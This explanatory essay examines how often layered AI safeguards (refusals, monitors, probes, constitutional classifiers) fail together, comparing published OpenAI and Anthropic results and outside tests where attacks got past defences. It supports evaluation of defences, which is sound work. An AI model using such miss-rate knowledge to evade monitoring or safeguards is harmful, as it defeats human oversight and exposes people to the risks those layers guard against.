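OpenAI and Anthropic describe layered safeguards in the documents they publish about their models, but few of the published results show how often the layers fail together.

| Source | What it measured | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent | Two monitoring tiers, each on its own set of cases | Neither the joint miss rate nor the system's |
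| Anthropic's tests of Claude Code's auto mode | The first stage alone, then both stages, on the same cases | The system's miss rate and the effect of the second stage |
| Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 | Attacks with and without an extra layer of probes | What the probes add against those attacks |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | Attacks on four assembled systems | Each system's rate, but not each layer's share |
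| OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio's requests, with safeguards on | The refusal rate, but not which layers failed |

The ChatGPT Agent card comes closest to assuming that controls won't fail together, because it reports no test of how often one attack gets past both the model's refusals and the monitoring.

Anthropic's probe test is more informative because it removes a layer from a working system. When the stronger attacker faced Fable 5.1, the probes let through about 23% of the attacks that the rest of the system would have missed. For Opus 5, the figure was 15% against the original attacker and 20% against the stronger one. This figure is more useful than the probes' overall miss rate for deciding whether to add them, because it already accounts for any tendency to miss the same attacks as the model.

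Some of the assembled-system results rest on very few failures. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the oldest system and 1 in the newest, but the published rates imply that they sent about 680,000 queries to the oldest and only 200,000 to the newest. If the two systems were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the newest about one time in seven. The newest may well be better, but these counts can't establish it. Likewise, auto mode's miss rate was measured at 17%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

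Outside testers have found more failures than developers' claims of layered protection might suggest. SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on and found that about one in six of the requests it thought the model should refuse got through. Patil describes a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich in which adaptive attacks beat 12 defences more than 90% of the time, although their builders had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The study tested individual defences, so it doesn't show how well a stack of them would work, but it is a strong reason to distrust a joint miss rate calculated from the builders' own figures.

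Alotaibi and Ahmed complain more broadly that practical guides recommend stacking safeguards on the grounds that their mistakes are probably uncorrelated, and that designers argue for this by pointing to how different the safeguards look instead of measuring it. A developer could answer the complaint for any two layers by publishing the four counts in the email owner's table, which would not reveal the attacks, and explaining how it chose the cases.
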